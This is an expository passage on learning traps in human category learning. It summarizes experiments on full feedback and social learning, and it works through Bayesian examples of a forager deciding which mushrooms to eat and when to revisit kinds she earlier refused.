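Learners rarely escape a learning trap by themselves, because they need information that their own choices don't produce. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which fewer than 5% of people who fell into the one-feature trap early on got out with extensive further practice.

#### Seeing the results of options not taken

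Full feedback was the most effective remedy in the experiments. It removed the gap between good and bad beans, and most people who had it in the bee task learned the full rule. It is also safe in principle, because the agent learns about an option without taking it. The computer could supply the missing results because the experimenters had decided in advance what every bean would do, but in a forest, somebody or something has to eat a mushroom to find out what it does.

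This remedy leads to a missed danger when the result the agent sees differs from the one it would have had itself. A fox may thrive on a mushroom that kills people. A companion may look well soon after a meal and die from it a year later, so the forager would have to wait as long as the slowest poison takes to act before she counted the result as good.

#### Watching what others choose

Two groups of researchers tested whether people in the one-feature trap would escape after watching someone else's choices without seeing the outcomes. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) first paired real participants. Only seven people in the trap had a partner who used the full rule, and one of the seven escaped. Their next experiment used computer partners programmed to follow a chosen rule. Hayes and colleagues showed participants the choices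 of an invented player in two uninterrupted blocks, which they think made the rule easier to work out.

| Rule that the trapped learners watched | Escaped, Budiono and colleagues | Escaped, Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | About a third | Nearly 40% |
| A rule based on the other feature | Under 10% | About 30% |
| Their own rule, or nobody | None | At most 7% |

Someone who relies on the other feature is also wrong, but approaches some of the friendly bees that the learner avoids, and those choices could have revealed the learner's mistake. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, watching a player with a worse rule did not mislead people who had already found the full rule. But among people who had no clear rule yet, 48% of those who watched a one-feature player adopted a one-feature rule, so watching others can also spread needless avoidance.

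People who escaped did so by trying the bees for themselves. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, trapped learners approached 64% of bees after watching a player who used the full rule, compared with 50% for those who watched a player who used their own rule. The same method can be dangerous in a forest. If the forager sees a stranger pick kind 40 and carry it home, and tries some herself that evening, she doesn't yet know whether it will kill the stranger.

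Even seeing the stranger alive and well may not be enough. Suppose a poisonous kind kills only half the people who eat it. Before she sees anyone eat kind 40, it has a 2% chance of being poisonous, so eating it carries a 1% risk of death. Seeing one healthy eater lowers that risk to about 0.5%, and she needs to see four before it falls below her threshold of 0.1%. This assumes that a poisonous kind would kill or spare each eater independently. If the four belong to one family with an inherited resistance, their survival is little better evidence than one person's.

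#### Re-examining old refusals

The forager can also reconsider her old refusals when she gets better evidence, though the passage of time alone is no reason to. This works best if she remembers why she refused each kind. If she turned down kind 40 because it looked like one that had killed a fox, and later learns that the fox died of something else, she can drop that reason without tasting anything. If she remembers only that kind 40 is bad, she can't tell which new evidence is relevant.

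A new test lets her recheck all 40 refused kinds at once. Suppose it passes 90% of edible kinds and 1% of lethal ones. An edible kind is then 90 times as likely to pass as a lethal one. She needs a factor of only about 20.4 to accept a kind that had a 2% chance of being lethal before the test, so a single pass is enough.

The risk comes from repeating the test. If she tests a lethal kind every year, forgets its earlier failures and eats it as soon as it passes, she has an 18% chance of eating it within 20 years.

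She can avoid this by counting every result, including the failures. A failure is about ten times as likely for a lethal kind as for an edible one, so one failure followed by one pass raises the odds that the kind is edible by a factor of only about nine. That is less than the required 20.4, so she should keep refusing. A second pass would raise the factor to about 800, which is enough, provided that the test's errors are independent from year to year.
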